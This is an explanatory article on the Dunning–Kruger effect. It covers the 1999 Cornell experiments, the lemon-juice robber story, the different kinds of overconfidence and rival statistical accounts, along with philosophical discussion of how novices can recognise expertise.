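# Why incompetent people may not know they are incompetent, and when they take on tasks beyond them

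## What does it mean to be unskilled and unaware of it?

People are unskilled and unaware of it when they do a task badly and believe they have done it well. The psychologists Kruger and Dunning (1999) gave the idea its modern form in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*. They tested Cornell University students on humour, logic and grammar, asked them how well they had done, and found that the lowest scorers overrated themselves the most. The bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that doing such a task well often takes the same knowledge as telling a good attempt from a bad one, so people who lack that knowledge have trouble noticing that they did badly. People now use "the Dunning–Kruger effect" to mean the finding, the explanation, or a much cruder idea about stupid people.

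### The lemon-juice robber

Kruger and Dunning began their paper with the story of McArthur Wheeler. In their telling, Wheeler robbed two Pittsburgh banks in broad daylight in 1995 with no visible disguise. Police arrested him that night, less than an hour after the eleven o'clock news showed the surveillance tapes. When officers played him the tapes, he stared and mumbled, "But I wore the juice." He thought lemon juice on his face would hide him from cameras.

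Newspaper reports from the time differ slightly from this account. The March 1996 *Pittsburgh Post-Gazette* article that Kruger and Dunning cite, transcribed in *6 January 1995* by the newsletter Odd this day (2026), dates the robberies to 6 January and the broadcast to 19 April. Wheeler therefore stayed free for more than three months after the robberies, and the famous hour was the time between the broadcast and his arrest. He also had a partner, whom an Associated Press brief in the Centre Daily Times (1996) names as Clifton Earl Johnson. Wheeler said Johnson had told him about the juice. (The brief dates the robbery to 5 January.) The two men took $5,200 from a bank in Swissvale, and according to the prosecutor they wore no masks because they were sure the juice would work. Wheeler was sentenced to more than 24 years for that robbery; the charges over the other bank did not stand.

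The 1999 paper leaves out the detail most relevant to its argument. Detectives told the *Post-Gazette* that Wheeler had doubts about the juice, so he put some on his face and took a Polaroid photograph of himself. He did not appear in the picture. The detectives guessed that the film was bad, that he had set the camera wrongly, or that he had pointed it away from his face. Wheeler did check his belief before acting on it, but he did not know enough to see that the check had gone wrong. Anyone who knew enough about cameras to see that would probably not have trusted the juice in the first place.

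The story is weak evidence. It relies on what some amused detectives remembered, and the robber took his bad idea from someone else. One case cannot show whether people who lack a skill generally fail to notice, or whether newspapers are just more likely to report on the ones who fail to notice.

### Three claims in one story

Wheeler's case is memorable partly because it runs three separate claims together, and much of the later writing on the subject does the same.

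The Dunning–Kruger pattern is the finding that people who score lowest on a task overestimate their score or rank by the most. The name does not imply any particular explanation.

Kruger and Dunning also proposed an explanation, the dual-burden account, in which lacking a skill both makes a person perform poorly and leaves them unable to notice how poorly they did.

Because unskilled people do not see their limits, they attempt tasks that are beyond them, sometimes when failure would have serious consequences.

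The lowest scorers could overestimate themselves the most even if they were as good as anyone at catching their own mistakes. This would happen if everybody guessed their own score imprecisely and a little too generously. Psychologists call this rival explanation the noise-plus-bias account.

Even if lacking a skill keeps people from noticing that they lack it, they may not take on tasks beyond them. A cook who cannot taste what is wrong with her sauces may never open a restaurant, because she does not want one or cannot get a bank loan. People consider more than their opinion of their own skill when they decide what to attempt. They also knowingly attempt things beyond them. A junior doctor alone on a night shift may begin a procedure she knows is too hard for her because nobody else is there to do it.

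Each claim therefore needs its own evidence. A chart of test scores against self-ratings is evidence about the pattern. To support the dual-burden account, researchers have to measure how well people can tell their good answers from their bad ones, and to support the consequence, they have to look at what people chose to do.

### The vocabulary of self-assessment

Metacognition is judging one's own thinking. A student uses it when she marks the words she is unsure of after a spelling test, and she uses it well if her mistakes are among those words. Kruger and Dunning describe it as knowing how well one is doing and when one is likely to be right or wrong.

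Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the actual rate of success. If a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain on each of a hundred days, it will rain on about seventy of them. Calibration describes many judgements taken together, so a single wrong forecast does not show that a forecaster is badly calibrated.

A percentile rank shows where a person stands in a group. Someone at the 80th percentile has done better than about 80% of the group. The students in the 1999 studies rated themselves on a scale from 0 (the very bottom) through 50 (exactly average) to 99 (the very top). A rank depends on the group as well as the person. An average chess player ranks near the top of a school club and near the bottom of a national tournament, even though her skill is the same in both. So people can get their own rank wrong by misjudging the others.

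The better-than-average effect is the tendency of most people to rate themselves above the average of their group. *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* (McIntosh and Della Sala, 2022) gives the standard example of drivers, most of whom think they drive better than average, although only half can be in the top half. (If nine people score 10 on a quiz and one scores 0, nine of the ten are above the mean of 9, but a majority can never be above the median, the score of the person in the middle.) The effect concerns the group as a whole and could occur even if good and bad drivers overrated themselves equally. The Dunning–Kruger pattern adds that the size of the error depends on skill.

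### One quiz-taker, three errors

In *The Trouble With Overconfidence* (2008), Moore and Healy sorted the literature into three meanings of "overconfident". A person can be overconfident in all three senses at once.

Suppose Nora takes a ten-question quiz and gets three answers right, but believes she got five. This is overestimation: she thinks she did better than she did on an absolute scale. She also believes she beat eight in ten of her classmates, when seven in ten beat her. This is overplacement, an error about how she compares with others. Finally, she is 90% sure that her score is between four and six, and it isn't. If she gives such ranges after twenty quizzes and only ten contain her true score, her ranges are too narrow for what she knows. Moore and Healy call this excessive certainty overprecision. When researchers ask people to estimate quantities such as the length of the Nile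 and to give ranges they are 90% sure contain the answers, fewer than half of the ranges do.

Roughly 64% of the empirical studies that Moore and Healy counted had examined overestimation, 31% excessive certainty and only 5% overplacement (though a search for "better-than-average" turned up another 146 articles). Researchers had mostly assumed that all three have the same cause. Moore and Healy found that overestimation and overplacement tend to go in opposite directions. People overestimate their scores on hard tasks but think they did worse than others, while on easy tasks they underestimate their scores but think they did better.

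Their explanation starts from what people know. After a quiz Nora has an imperfect impression of how she did, and an even poorer idea of how anyone else did. A sensible person in that position blends the impression with what she expected beforehand:

estimate = *w* × (score expected beforehand) + (1 − *w*) × (impression of the score)

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the impression is less informative. It is therefore larger for her estimate of other people than for her estimate of herself.

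Suppose Nora expected a score of 5 on a quiz, but the quiz was hard and everyone, including her, scored 2. Her impression of her own score is about right, at 2. To estimate her score, she gives her expectation a weight of one third and her impression the rest, and gets 3. For the others, she gives her expectation a weight of two thirds, and gets 4. She overestimates her own score and also thinks she is below average, although everyone did equally badly. If the quiz was easy and everyone scored 8, the same weights make her guess 7 for herself and 6 for the others, so she underestimates her score but wrongly thinks she is above average.

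None of this requires vanity or a lack of insight, but it means that researchers cannot treat a finding about rank as a finding about scores. A study in which weak students place themselves too high in the class shows overplacement. To learn whether the students also misjudged their own answers, the researcher has to ask how many they think they got right. For the claim about consequences, the relevant error is usually overestimation, which Moore and Healy define to include overrating one's chance of success. A person deciding whether to rewire a house needs to know whether they can do it safely, rather than whether they would do it better than their neighbours.

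### What the claim does not say

Kruger and Dunning's claim is about specific skills, not general intelligence. In a footnote they explain that by "incompetent" they mean less competent than one's peers at a particular thing, that this is a matter of degree, and that they do not suppose the same people to be incompetent at anything else. The peers were undergraduates at a selective university, so a student in the bottom quarter on the grammar test may have written better English than most people in the country, and may have been the best in the group at judging jokes. In popular use, however, the Dunning–Kruger effect has become a theory of stupidity. McIntosh and Della Sala point to a YouTube clip in which the comedian John Cleese explains that stupid people are too stupid to know they are stupid.

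Low scorers rate themselves far above their true level but usually somewhat below where high scorers rate themselves, so it is also a misreading to say that the ignorant are more confident than the experts. In one of the logic studies, the bottom quarter put their test performance at the 62nd percentile and the top quarter put theirs at the 68th, a gap of six points when the real gap was 74. There was one small exception in the same study, where the weakest students guessed on average that they had answered 14.2 of the 20 questions correctly and the strongest guessed 14.0. McIntosh and Della Sala describe the well-known chart on which confidence shoots up to a "Mt. Stupid" among near-beginners as an artistic invention that plots no real data.

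Kruger and Dunning acknowledged that unskilled people sometimes know they are unskilled. For example, they doubted that many of their readers would challenge Michael Jordan to one-on-one basketball.

The last misuse of the effect is as an insult. McIntosh and Della Sala observe that calling an opponent a victim of it seems impossible to rebut, because any denial looks like further proof that the opponent lacks awareness. But the effect is a difference between group averages. Many confident people are confident because they are skilled, and nobody can tell from confidence alone whether a particular person is one of them. The accuser would have to find out how skilled the opponent is, and the label would then add very little.

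### Earlier versions

The idea is much older than the experiments. Kruger and Dunning quote Charles Darwin, who wrote in 1871 that "ignorance more frequently begets confidence than does knowledge". He was writing about people who declared that nobody could ever discover the origin of man. McIntosh and Della Sala quote Bertrand Russell, who complained that "those who feel certainty are stupid" while people with imagination and understanding are full of doubt. Read literally, both men say that the ignorant are surer of themselves than the knowledgeable, which the data mostly do not show. Neither explains why ignorance should have this effect.

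Kruger and Dunning took the epigraph of their paper from William Ian Miller's book *Humiliation* (1993). Miller writes that an essential feature of a certain kind of incompetence is that the person who has it cannot know that he has it. To know it, he adds, "would already be to remedy a good portion of the offense". This is the dual-burden account in brief, and Kruger and Dunning went on to test an odd implication of it. If insight comes with the skill, then one way to show people that they are incompetent is to teach them the skill.

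## Why would lacking a skill hide the lack of it?

Kruger and Dunning use grammar to explain their argument. A writer needs to know the same rules to write a grammatical sentence and to check whether a sentence is grammatical. If she does not know them, she will make mistakes and miss them when she rereads her work.

Kruger and Dunning claim that people use the same skills to judge their own competence and everyone else's. Suppose a writer called Maya believes that "I" is always more correct than "me" after "and". She writes, "The committee gave the prize to Anna and I." When she rereads the sentence carefully, she applies the same rule and misses the mistake. When a colleague writes "to Anna and me", she thinks he is wrong.

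The argument has five steps:

1. To give right answers in some area, a person needs certain knowledge.
2. To tell whether an answer is right, a person needs the same knowledge.
3. Some people lack this knowledge.
4. So these people give many wrong answers and cannot tell which of their answers are wrong.
5. So these people believe that they have done well.

Whether incompetent people are unable to tell that they did a task badly depends on how much the skills needed to do the task overlap with those needed to judge it. Even if they cannot tell, they may be unsure how well they did rather than believe they did well.

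### Do doing and judging take the same knowledge?

The skills of answering and of judging answers overlap most on a multiple-choice test, where answering means judging the options. A student who could see that option B was better than the one she had ticked would switch to B. The mistakes she hands in are therefore the ones she could not correct, though she may suspect some of them because she knows where she guessed.

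On other tasks, judging is much easier than doing. Anyone who knows the rules of sudoku can check a finished grid, and a diner who could never make hollandaise can see that it has curdled. Kruger and Dunning say only that the skills needed to do a task and to judge it are "often" the same. *Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) treats complete overlap as a special case. In the more general theory it uses, the process of judging one's performance is linked to the process of performing but separate from it.

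Where the overlap holds, a person's blind spots should match the gaps in what they know. *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) describes a study that fits this pattern. First-year nursing students dressed a wound and then watched a recording of themselves with an instructor. On average, the students saw about three mistakes that could have contaminated the wound, while the instructors saw more than six. The students caught 92% of the glove errors that their instructors saw, presumably because they had been taught about gloves, but only 15% of the errors with swabs and 24% of those with cleaning solutions.

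### The missing premise

Ruth, another writer, has never been able to remember when to use "affect" and when to use "effect", so she guesses. Like Maya, she lacks the knowledge to recognise the right answer, but she knows that she lacks it. If someone asks her how many of ten such sentences she got right, she will probably say about five, which is what guessing would give her on average.

If people cannot tell their right answers from their wrong ones, we should expect them to be uncertain. To explain why they overestimate themselves instead, we must also assume that they tend to think an answer is right when they cannot tell whether it is.

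Suppose a student takes a ten-question quiz and gets four answers right. She believes she got two right and five wrong, and she is unsure about the other three. If she counts those three as right, she will estimate her score at five, one more than she got.

Her estimate depends on what she does with the three unsure answers. If *d* is the share of them that she assumes are right, then

estimate = 2 + 3*d*

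If she counts them all as wrong, she will guess a score of two, which is two too low. If she treats each one as a coin toss, she will guess 3.5, which is still slightly too low. Her insight into her own answers is the same in every case, but she overestimates her score only if *d* is more than two thirds.

Now suppose a stronger student gets nine answers right on the same quiz. She is sure that eight are right and one is wrong, and she is unsure about the last. If she is just as optimistic, she will correctly guess that she got nine right. Both students assume that the answers they are unsure about are right, but the weaker one assumes this about three answers and the stronger one about only one. Lacking knowledge adds to overestimation here by leaving more answers to be optimistic about, though it does not cause the optimism.

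The noise-plus-bias account also relies on an optimistic default. As McIntosh and colleagues describe it, people's imprecise guesses drift towards some common value. If that value is high, it will be far too high for an unskilled person and about right for a skilled one. The two accounts therefore disagree about something quite narrow, which is whether unskilled people also have less insight into their individual answers. (This is why Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths (2021), in *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect supports insensitivity to evidence*, compared two versions of a single model of self-estimation.)

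### Why people assume they are right

Kruger and Dunning argue that people usually choose the option that seems most reasonable to them, so if they fail to see that they have done badly, they will assume that they have done well. This argument has some merit, because few people taking a test write down an answer while thinking that a different one is better. But the best answer they can come up with may still be poor, and people often know this. For example, a tourist who cannot read the menu points to the dish that looks most promising, but is not at all confident about what will arrive.

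People may therefore rely on their general opinion of themselves to decide whether their best guess is a good one. Dunning describes an experiment in which he and Ehrlinger gave students a ten-item reasoning test. They told some students that it measured "abstract reasoning", which students at their university generally believed they were good at, and told others that it measured "computer programming skills", which students generally believed they lacked. The two groups scored the same, but the abstract reasoning group thought they had answered 10% more items correctly and ranked themselves 12 percentile points higher.

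Critcher and Dunning later repeated this experiment but gave half of the students the label only after they had finished the test. The late label did not affect the students' estimates of how they had done. If students had based these estimates only on their opinion of themselves when the researchers asked, a late label should have worked as well as an early one. Dunning concludes that people's opinions of themselves change how a test feels while they are taking it. In other studies, people who thought they were good at a task said the answers came faster and with less struggle.

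The same experiments show that people's default view of their own ability is not always favorable. A person who thinks she is hopeless at programming will think she did badly on a programming test whether or not she did. The argument that lacking a skill inflates self-ratings therefore works only in areas where people already think they are fairly good.

Maya, by contrast, has no doubts. Her rule gives the same answer every time, and applying it feels to her just like applying a correct one. In the quiz example, she would put wrong answers in the pile of answers she believes are right, so she would overestimate her score even if she counted every unsure answer as wrong.

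Dunning gives several examples of false beliefs that people hold in this way. Many people think a ball rolled through a coiled tube will keep curving when it comes out, but it goes straight. In a survey of Americans about welfare, the most confident respondents thought 25% of families received it, when the true figure was closer to 7%. Respondents who believed welfare took up 15% of the federal budget were as confident as those who gave the correct figure of 1%.

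This makes the argument stronger for people with a wrong rule, because it can explain their overconfidence without an extra premise. But these people are misinformed rather than uninformed, and a test score does not distinguish between the two. Maya, who is misinformed, could get the same low mark on a grammar test as Ruth, who is uninformed, but only Maya would be surprised.

### Reach-around knowledge

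Ruth's honest uncertainty may also be less common than it seems, because people who know nothing about a question can often work out a plausible answer from what they know about other questions. Dunning calls this "reach-around" knowledge.

The cleanest evidence comes from asking people about things that do not exist, since nobody can know anything about them. Paulhus and colleagues asked people how familiar they were with 150 topics, 30 of which the researchers had invented. People claimed at least some knowledge of 44% of the real topics and about 25% of the invented ones. Graeff did the same with consumer products and found that people were more willing to claim knowledge of Yamijitsu stereos and Barjolet cheeses than of Thompson drill bits, though none of these brands exists. Dunning attributes this to people having a general impression of Japanese stereos and French cheeses to draw on,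 while they can infer nothing about a drill bit from the name Thompson.

Some people also give opinions about laws that don't exist. When pollsters asked about a fictitious "agricultural trade act" and offered "don't know" as an answer, 11% of respondents gave an opinion. Without that option, about 36% did. Respondents in such surveys often say things that sound sensible, such as that shipments from Japan are killing American products.

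These results are less dramatic than they first appear. People claimed no knowledge of about three quarters of Paulhus's invented topics, and most of the opinions about the trade act disappeared when the pollsters gave people an easy way to admit ignorance. Someone who claims to know Barjolet may be thinking of a real cheese with a similar name. Still, reach-around knowledge explains how people can completely lack the relevant knowledge and yet feel they have a reasonable idea. On an ordinary quiz, where the questions are about real things, it sometimes gives them the right answer.

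### Solutions nobody thought of

The mistakes so far have been wrong answers, which people can at least look back at. People also fail by leaving things out. Dunning imagines a couple making their house safe for a new baby. They put gates on the stairs and a barrier round the fireplace, look up what to do about electrical sockets, and then relax. They never think of the cords on the window blinds, which could strangle a child, so they can't take that omission into account when they judge how well they have done.

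Caputo and Dunning studied such errors of omission in 2005 with the word game Boggle, in which players look for words in a four-by-four grid of letters. Participants spent three minutes on each of three puzzles and then rated their performance and their ability. Some got puzzles that contained many more words, so two people who found the same number of words could have missed very different numbers.

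On average, participants thought they had missed 18 words when they had missed 154, and their guesses had no reliable relationship to the true number. The researchers calculated how much each factor counted towards participants' ratings of their own ability, and found a weight of 0.63 for words found and zero for words missed. After the researchers told participants how many words they had missed, missed words had a weight of −0.29, so the more words people had missed, the lower they rated their ability. In a follow-up study, participants who learned what they had missed also bet less money that they could beat another student at the game.

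People had therefore ignored their omissions only because they did not know about them, and were quite willing to mark themselves down once they did. Jarrett (2005), in *You can’t be blamed for the unknown unknowns*, reports that the researchers tested hundreds of students, whose self-ratings also became more accurate when they had to find an artist's name hidden in his paintings or spot grammatical errors in a passage.

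Graduate students in psychology did no better on a task much closer to their work. Caputo and Dunning inserted varying numbers of flaws into four studies and emailed students around the United States, asking them to criticise the methods. When the students rated their own performance, they did not account for how many flaws they had missed. After learning what they had missed, they lowered their opinion of their skill at research methods in general, but not of the skills they used in their own research.

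Boggle probably exaggerates the problem. The fifteen words in Dunning's sample grid include "knife" and "mink", but also "knop", "jink" and "fie", and a player might reasonably not count missing "knop" as a failure. A more important limitation is that skilled players do not know what they have missed either. The results matter more for unskilled people only because they miss more. If everyone guesses that they missed about 18 words, the person who missed the most will have the least accurate guess, so this is another case of a shared default that is worst for the weakest performers.

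Everyday tasks are less likely than Boggle to come with a list of correct answers. Jarrett quotes Caputo and Dunning's remark that nobody can list all the solutions to a task such as "composing a classic country and western song". A songwriter can compare her song with other songs, but not with the better ones she might have written. Similarly, a doctor who has never heard of a disease will not notice that she failed to consider it, and she may never find out if the patient recovers anyway.

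### Where the argument does not apply

Kruger and Dunning thought the argument applied to areas such as grammar and logic, in which doing something well mostly takes knowledge. In sport, people can understand exactly how to do something and still be unable to do it. Kruger and Dunning imagine a golfer who knows all about club selection and course management. He watches his partner drive the ball 250 yards down the fairway, and then hits his own 150 yards forward and 50 yards to the right. Dunning also notes that a basketball player needs only eyesight to tell whether his free throws go in, but needs technique and coordination to make them.

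A review by Mabe and West, which Dunning cites, fits this idea. It collected studies that compared people's ratings of their own skill with measurements of it. The correlation between the two, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none, was about 0.47 for athletic tasks, 0.17 for interpersonal ability and 0.04 for managerial skill. In one study, college football players agreed with their coaches about their own strength, speed and size, but rated themselves higher than their coaches did on mental toughness, coordination and "football sense".

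A simpler explanation for these differences is that some traits are easier to define in flattering ways. A player can measure his strength with a barbell, but he can define "mental toughness" as whatever he has a lot of. Kruger and Dunning list this habit of defining vague traits favorably as a separate cause of inflated self-ratings. The Dunning–Kruger pattern also appears in simple physical tasks. In earlier experiments that McIntosh and colleagues describe, people pointed at a dot or recalled where it had been, and the least skilled again overestimated themselves the most. We would not expect this result if the pattern arose only when people need the same knowledge to do a task and to judge how well they did it.

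The golfer also benefits from seeing at once where his ball has gone. On many tasks the results come late or show only part of what matters. Dunning mentions people who rewire their houses after watching a neighbour do it once. When such a person finishes, the lamp comes on, which shows that the circuit is complete but not that the connection behind the wall is safe, and he does not know that he needs to check the connection separately.

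Finally, people have to know, or seem to know, a minimum amount before they can overrate themselves. Kruger and Dunning point out that most people easily recognise that they cannot translate Slovenian proverbs or rebuild an eight-cylinder engine. If they are biased about such tasks, they rate themselves as worse than their peers. Dunning adds that very few people would volunteer to perform a triple bypass on a friend, but many football fans in pubs think they could manage the team better than its manager. Years of talking about football have given these fans enough ideas to feel that they could do the job.

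This threshold is plausible but hard to test. Kruger and Dunning admit that their data do not directly address when unskilled people will overestimate themselves. Unless researchers can independently measure how much apparent knowledge is enough, they can explain any result afterwards by saying that people who overrated themselves were above the threshold and people who did not were below it.

### Can a novice recognise an expert?

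Philosophers have also asked how anyone could recognise knowledge that they do not have. In Plato's dialogue *Charmides*, Socrates and Critias try to define *sophrosyne*, a virtue usually translated as temperance or self-control. Critias suggests that it is a kind of knowledge about knowledge, which lets a person know what they do and do not know.

Socrates first doubts that knowledge about knowledge could exist. He compares it to a kind of sight that sees itself and other kinds of sight but no colours, which he cannot imagine. He then asks what use it would be if it did exist. People learn about health from medicine, so someone who had only knowledge about knowledge might be able to tell that a man knew something, but not that what he knew was medicine. To tell a real doctor from a quack, one has to examine what he says and does about health and disease, and only another doctor can do that.

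Socrates regrets this conclusion, because he thinks the knowledge that Critias describes would be wonderful. People who had it would never attempt things they did not know how to do, but would find those who did know and hand them the work. But he cannot see how such knowledge would be possible, and the dialogue ends without a definition.

Socrates' point about doctors relies on the same premise as Kruger and Dunning's argument, that judging takes the same knowledge as doing, but he draws a more cautious conclusion from it. He infers only that a person without medical knowledge cannot tell whether someone is a doctor, not that such a person will think himself a doctor.

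In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks what a novice should do when two people who claim to be experts disagree. She cannot settle the matter by judging their arguments directly, because the arguments rest on claims that she would need expertise to check.

Goldman thinks she can still look for indirect evidence. She can watch the two experts debate and notice whether one keeps answering the other's objections while the other does not. She can find out whether further experts agree with one side, what credentials each person has, and whether either has an interest in the outcome. She can also look at their track records, because a claim that only experts can assess now may become one that anybody can assess later. Goldman's example is a prediction of a solar eclipse. Most people cannot work out whether an eclipse will happen on a certain day a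 century from now, but anyone in the right place on that day can see whether it does.

Each kind of evidence has weaknesses. A debater can be fluent without knowing the subject well. If a hundred people agree because they all follow the same guru, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion, so the novice needs to know whether they reached their views independently. Goldman is neither very hopeful nor very gloomy about the novice's chances.

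His list also applies to people trying to judge themselves. According to the dual-burden argument, an unskilled person cannot find her mistakes by examining her own answers, but she can still use other evidence. Maya will never discover that "to Anna and I" is wrong by rereading it. She might notice that three editors have changed it to "to Anna and me", but then she has to decide whether they know more grammar than she does.

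## What did the original experiments find?

Kruger and Dunning tested four predictions in 1999. Compared with skilled people, unskilled people should overestimate themselves more, be worse at recognising good work, and learn less about themselves from seeing what others do. Teaching them the skill should also help them see their limits. The overestimation was large and appeared on every test. The evidence that it comes from a lack of insight is weaker, and the best of it comes from an unusual logic puzzle.

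### Jokes, logic, grammar and cards

The Cornell students mostly took part for course credit. In the humour study, 65 of them rated thirty jokes from 1 to 11. Kruger and Dunning had emailed the same jokes to professional comedians, eight of whom sent back ratings. The comedians gave an average of 9.6 to a joke about telling a child that rain is God crying, probably because of something the child did, and 1.3 to a riddle about a man's shadow. The researchers dropped one comedian whose ratings did not agree with the others, and scored each student by how closely their ratings matched those of the remaining seven.

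The students then ranked their ability to recognise what is funny against that of the average Cornell student. The 16 students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average and placed themselves at the 58th.

A student who disagrees with seven comedians may just have different taste, as Kruger and Dunning acknowledged, so their other tests had definite right answers. They gave 45 psychology students twenty logic questions from a law school admission guide. Another 84 students took a twenty-question grammar test, and 140 students from a human development course solved ten logic puzzles about cards. This time the students estimated how many questions they had got right as well as where they ranked. These are the averages for the bottom and top quarters:

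| Test | Group | Actual percentile | Guessed percentile | Actual score | Guessed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic (out of 20) | Bottom 11 | 12 | 62 | 9.6 | 14.2 |
| | Top 13 | 86 | 68 | 16.9 | 14.0 |
| Grammar (out of 20) | Bottom 17 | 10 | 61 | 9.2 | 12.9 |
| | Top 19 | 89 | 70 | 16.4 | 16.9 |
| Cards (out of 10) | Bottom 37 | 13 | 53 | 0.3 | 5.5 |
| | Top 28 | 90 | 79 | 10.0 | 8.9 |

Judging from the statistics in the 1999 paper, the bottom quarter on the logic test overrated their rank by 50 percentile points, give or take about ten. This group had only eleven students, but that is enough to establish an error this big. Some overestimation was inevitable, however, because the researchers had picked these students for their low scores.

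### Ranks and scores

On average, students in the logic class put their test performance at the 61st percentile, when the true average has to be about the 50th. But their average guess at their score was 13.3, very close to the actual average of 12.9, so they overestimated their rank but not their scores. Students in the other two classes overestimated both. Their average guess was 15.2 on the grammar test, where the actual average was 13.3, and 6.6 on the cards, where it was 4.9.

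Errors also look more dramatic as percentiles. The bottom quarter on the logic test overestimated their scores by 4.6 questions, which Scientific American describes as "not terrible self-assessment". But the top and bottom quarters were only 7.3 questions apart, which amounted to 74 percentile points. Each question was worth about ten points, so an error of 4.6 questions was worth about 46. The two measures mostly describe the same mistake, which would have looked smaller in percentiles if the scores in the class had been more spread out.

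Students knew more about their scores than about their ranks. On the grammar test, their actual scores had a correlation of 0.54 with the scores they guessed and 0.19 with the ranks they guessed.

Low scorers' guesses about their rank also don't fit well with their other guesses. In a follow-up, *Why the unskilled are unaware* (2008), Ehrlinger, Johnson and colleagues, including Kruger and Dunning, reported what students thought the average student had scored. The bottom quarter on the grammar test thought they had got 65% of the questions right and the average student had got 69%, yet they placed themselves at the 61st percentile. Both beliefs could be true only if a few very high scores had pulled the average up. The same mismatch appeared on the logic test, the card test and a course exam. Many low scorers seem to have suspected they had done slightly worse than average, but still chose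 a number above 50 when asked for a percentile.

### Marking other people's tests

Kruger and Dunning next checked whether low scorers could recognise good work by other people. Four to six weeks after the grammar test, they invited the bottom and top quarters of scorers back, and everyone came. Each student received five tests that classmates had completed, and estimated how many questions each classmate had answered correctly. The researchers told the students that the scores on these five tests had the same average and spread as the whole class's scores.

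The researchers correlated the grades each student gave with the true scores. The correlation averaged 0.37 for the bottom quarter of students and 0.66 for the top quarter. Over all five tests, the bottom students' grades were off by a total of 17.4 questions and the top students' by 9.2.

The students then looked at their own tests again and gave new ratings. Dunning reports that the top quarter raised their estimates of their test rank from about the 70th percentile to the 80th, and of their general grammar ability from the 72nd to the 77th. The bottom quarter had seen better work than their own but still did not recognize that theirs was poor. Their estimates of their test rank rose from the 61st to the 65th and of their ability fell from the 67th to the 63rd, changes small enough to be due to chance.

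This makes sense if students used their own answers as the answer key, as Maya did when she thought her colleague's "to Anna and me" was wrong. The top students' key would have been 82% right and the bottom students' only 46%.

Still, a correlation of 0.37 means the low scorers could tell better tests from worse ones to some extent. The difference between the groups is also uncertain, because each correlation comes from only five tests and the difference only just reached statistical significance. An exact repeat of the study could easily find a much smaller one. Dunning does cite a similar result from another group. After medical students watched recordings of their peers interviewing a patient's parent, the best interviewers raised their self-ratings to a more accurate level, while the worst did not change theirs.

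### Why the best students underrated themselves

The top quarter ranked themselves too low on every test. Kruger and Dunning attributed this to the false-consensus effect, the tendency to assume that other people think and answer as we do. A student who finds a grammar test easy assumes her classmates do too. She knows she got about 17 questions right but thinks this is an ordinary score.

The grammar study fits this explanation well. The top students guessed their scores almost exactly but underestimated their rank. After grading their classmates' tests, they raised their estimates of their rank but not of their scores, as we would expect if they had been wrong only about other people.

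The logic study fits less well, because the top students also misjudged their scores, guessing almost three questions too low.

Ehrlinger and colleagues tried to separate the two errors, using the three 1999 tests with right answers and an exam of their own. They worked out how much weight students gave to each of their guesses when they estimated their rank. With scores as percentages, and averaging over the four studies, the formula was

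guessed percentile = constant + 1.00 × (guess at own score) − 0.56 × (guess at average score) + individual error

They then estimated what rank each student would have given if they had guessed either their own score or the average score correctly. The top quarter belonged at the 88th percentile but had placed themselves at the 74th. They would have said the 79th if they had known their own scores, and the 80th if they had known the average. The two errors therefore mattered about equally, and together they explain nearly all of the gap.

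Students in the bottom quarter ranked themselves too high because they overestimated their own scores. They placed themselves at the 58th percentile but belonged at the 13th. Knowing their own scores would have lowered their estimate to the 28th percentile, whereas knowing the average score would have raised it to the 63rd, because they had overestimated their classmates' scores too.

Top performers made errors about themselves, so Dunning oversimplified when he later wrote of them, "They get themselves right. What they get wrong is other people." Some of those errors were unavoidable, though. On the card test, everyone in the top quarter had a perfect score, so any wrong guess about their own score had to be too low.

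### Ten minutes of training

The card puzzles come from the psychologist Peter Wason. In one, four cards show A, 7, B and 4, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. The student has to say which cards to turn over to test the rule.

The answer is A and 4. An even number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 4. The 7 doesn't matter, because the rule allows anything behind an odd number. People who consistently get these puzzles wrong usually turn over only the A, or the A and the 7, the number the rule seems to be about.

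After the 140 students had done ten such puzzles and rated themselves, Kruger and Dunning gave a random half a short training packet on how to test rules like this. The other half spent the same ten minutes on an unrelated task. Then all the students marked each of their own answers as right or wrong and rated themselves again.

In the bottom quarter, the 19 trained students correctly judged whether they had got a question right for 9.3 of their ten answers, compared with 3.5 for the 18 untrained students. The trained students lowered their estimated score from 5.3 to 1.0 and their estimated rank on the test from the 51st percentile to the 32nd. They also lowered their rating of their general logical ability from the 55th percentile to the 44th, although the lesson should have improved it. The untrained students raised their estimated score slightly, from 5.8 to 6.3.

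This is the 1999 paper's best evidence for the dual-burden account. The researchers assigned the training at random, and the difference is far too large to be chance, so they could be fairly sure that the training caused it. Trained students in the top quarter raised their estimates of their test rank from the 78th percentile to the 87th, so the packet did not just make everyone humbler.

But the bottom quarter had solved an average of only 0.3 of the ten puzzles. For someone with no right answers at all,

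answers judged correctly = 10 − answers marked as right

The untrained students had almost no right answers. They correctly judged whether an answer was right or wrong in 3.5 cases, so they must have marked about 6.5 answers as right, which is almost the same as the 6.3 they gave as their score. The figure of 3.5 therefore adds little to the finding that they overestimated their scores. We cannot tell from it whether they were bad at separating right answers from wrong ones, because they had so few right answers. Studying that requires people with a mixture of both, such as the far larger sample that Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths used in 2021.

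### A shared wrong rule

The bottom quarter's score of 0.3 is worse than chance. There are 16 ways to choose from four cards, so a student who chose at random would solve about 0.6 of the ten puzzles on average. The low score suggests that many of these students were carefully following a wrong rule.

Dunning describes how he and Williams later reanalyzed the same data. They picked out the 36 students who had each used a single method on all ten puzzles. Of these, 28 got every puzzle right and guessed, on average, that they had solved 8.9. The other eight got every puzzle wrong and guessed an average of 8.3. Like Maya with her rule about "and I", these eight had no reason to doubt themselves.

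These eight account for only part of the overestimation, though. If the whole bottom quarter guessed 5.5 on average and the eight guessed 8.3, the other 29 must have guessed about 4.7. Those 29 were less consistent and less confident than the eight, but still much too confident.

The card puzzles are close to ideal for showing that training brings insight, because one rule solves all of them. A student who learns the rule in ten minutes can look back and see that every one of her answers breaks it. Grammar is different. A student who spends ten minutes on "who" and "whom" will notice her old mistakes with those two words and keep missing all the others. We would therefore expect training to improve people's insight into their grammar slowly, one rule at a time. Kruger and Dunning did not test this. (Nor did they give the trained students any new puzzles, so their remark that "the incompetent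 had become experts" relies on how well these students marked their old answers.)

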